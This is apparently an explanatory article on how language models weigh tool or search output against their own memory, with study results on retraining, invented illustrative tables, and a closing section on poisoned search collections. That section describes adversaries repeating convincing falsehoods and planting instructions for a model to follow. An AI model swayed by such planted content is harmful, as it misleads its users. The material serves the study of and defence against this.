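*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested 11 models on chemistry questions with and without search. With search, the models got wrong an average of 6.7 percent of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, with a range from 2.7 to 14.1 percent. Some of those answers may have changed by chance. The average loss is far below 56.4 percent because ordinary search doesn't return a plausible wrong answer every time. Overall, search raised average accuracy from 37 to 81 percent.

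### Can reinforcement learning teach a model to doubt its tools?

Yang, Song and colleagues also trained three models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers whether the search results were right or wrong.

| Model | Repeats plausible wrong result, before → after | Accuracy with right results, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% → 80.6% | 92.8% → 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% → 71.3% | 94.5% → 94.7% |
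| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% → 68.1% | 95.5% → 95.5% |

The training deliberately included wrong results, but the models' trust in tool output changed little. Ordinary search training gives models less practice at handling wrong results, because its search collections rarely contain deliberate errors.

A possible reason for the small effect comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained very small models, most with about 10 million weights, to play puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80 percent of the time. In a share ν of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After the key has failed k times, the probability that the lock has changed is

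π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5 percent, this probability is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44 percent. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. After reinforcement learning, those rates were 10 and 77 percent. The outcome reward moved the models towards the better choice in both situations, so it doesn't always make a model stick to what it learned first.

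That changed when the models had rarely seen anyone switch. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 of these decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to use it, and the models became even less likely to try it. GRPO can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt in a group switches and succeeds. It would have the same problem with a search agent that hardly ever rejects a plausible result. This may not fully explain the table above, since those models avoided the wrong answer in 17 to 33 percent of cases before training.

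### The opposite error

A model that ignores all tool output would pass every test described so far in which the tool is wrong and memory is right, but it would fail whenever its memory is out of date. A sound test must therefore also include questions where the tool is right and memory is wrong. The invented counts below are for 1,000 questions.

| Invented counts | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
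| Memory right | 540 | 60 |
| Memory wrong | 360 | 40 |

Three invented models would do as follows.

| Invented model | Keeps right memory when the tool is wrong | Follows right tool when memory is wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 0 of 60 | 360 of 360 | 900 |
| Always ignores the tool | 60 of 60 | 0 of 360 | 600 |
| Weighs the two | 40 of 60 | 345 of 360 | 925 |

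The second model would rank first on a test that used only the 60 questions in the top right cell, even though it gives the fewest right answers overall. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because the first model scores almost as high as the third but repeats all 100 of the tool's errors. On the 40 questions where both sources are wrong, the best response is to express doubt, but doing so doesn't add to a count of right answers.

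The table also shows that following a wrong tool can be reasonable. When only one of the tool and the model's own answer is right, the tool is right in 360 of 420 cases. A model with no other clue should therefore follow the tool every time, even though it would miss the 60 questions it could have answered correctly alone.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations of right or wrong memory and right or wrong tool output. They first had each model answer from memory, then showed it a right or wrong tool result. When the model's answer was right and the tool was wrong, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 percent of cases. When the answer was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1 percent. The researchers then used SFT to teach the models to choose the correct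 source.

| Response | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps right memory when the tool is wrong | 17.1% → 31.6% | 10.9% → 53.4% |
| Follows right tool when memory is wrong | 93.1% → 92.8% | 86.0% → 57.9% |
| Abstains after a tool error | 84.4% → 70.1% | 73.9% → 16.2% |

Mistral improved the most on the first row, but much of that improvement came from rejecting the tool's output more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the model nearly stopped abstaining after errors. Among conflicts where one source is right, the retrained Mistral beats the original if the tool is right less than about 60 percent of the time.

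How often that holds varies widely between models. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) tested older models on benchmark questions, once from memory and once with tools. When the two answers differed and one was right, the tool-based answer was the right one 73 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 42 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 3 percent for a small Llama model. The wrong tool-based answers include those where the model misused the tool. Retraining like Mistral's would suit some of these models and harm others.

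Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make the general argument. If a tool is right in a share q of cases, any fixed rule for trusting it has an expected score of

S(q) = q × (score when the tool is right) + (1 − q) × (score when it is wrong)

In the invented example, always following the tool scores q and always ignoring it scores 0.6, so following it is better only when q is above 0.6. To do well at every level of reliability, a model needs an estimate of how often the tool is right and evidence about its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran's system has the model write down what it knows and attaches a confidence to each note. When the supplied facts were wrong, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered 67.0 percent of the questions it could answer alone, up from 8.2 percent.

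### Accidents and hostile content

All these tests concern wrong information, whatever its cause. Unlike a random fault, someone trying to mislead a model can choose the most convincing falsehood, repeat it, and add instructions for the model to follow. Tao and Yin treat such instructions as separate from what they test, where only the evidence changes and the agent's task stays the same.

Yang, Zeng and Li's result shows why a model that handles an isolated error may not handle a more persistent one. They used an exact-match reward to train Qwen2.5-7B to search, then added false passages to the search collection. The percentages are shares of the questions each model had answered correctly with the unaltered collection.

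| False passages added | Untrained model gives the false answer | Trained model gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Eight, repeating the same claim | 58.8% | 67.7% |

Training improved the model's results when there was one false passage but worsened them when there were eight. In both conditions, the trained model found the passage with the true answer more often than the untrained model did. But with eight false passages, when it didn't find the true one, it gave the false answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for the untrained model. Part of that difference may come from the trained model abstaining less often.

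Websites also copy each other's mistakes innocently, so repetition alone doesn't prove hostile intent. This experiment included no hostile instructions, and resisting them wouldn't protect a model from accidental errors. A model could refuse every instruction in a search result and still repeat last year's price.
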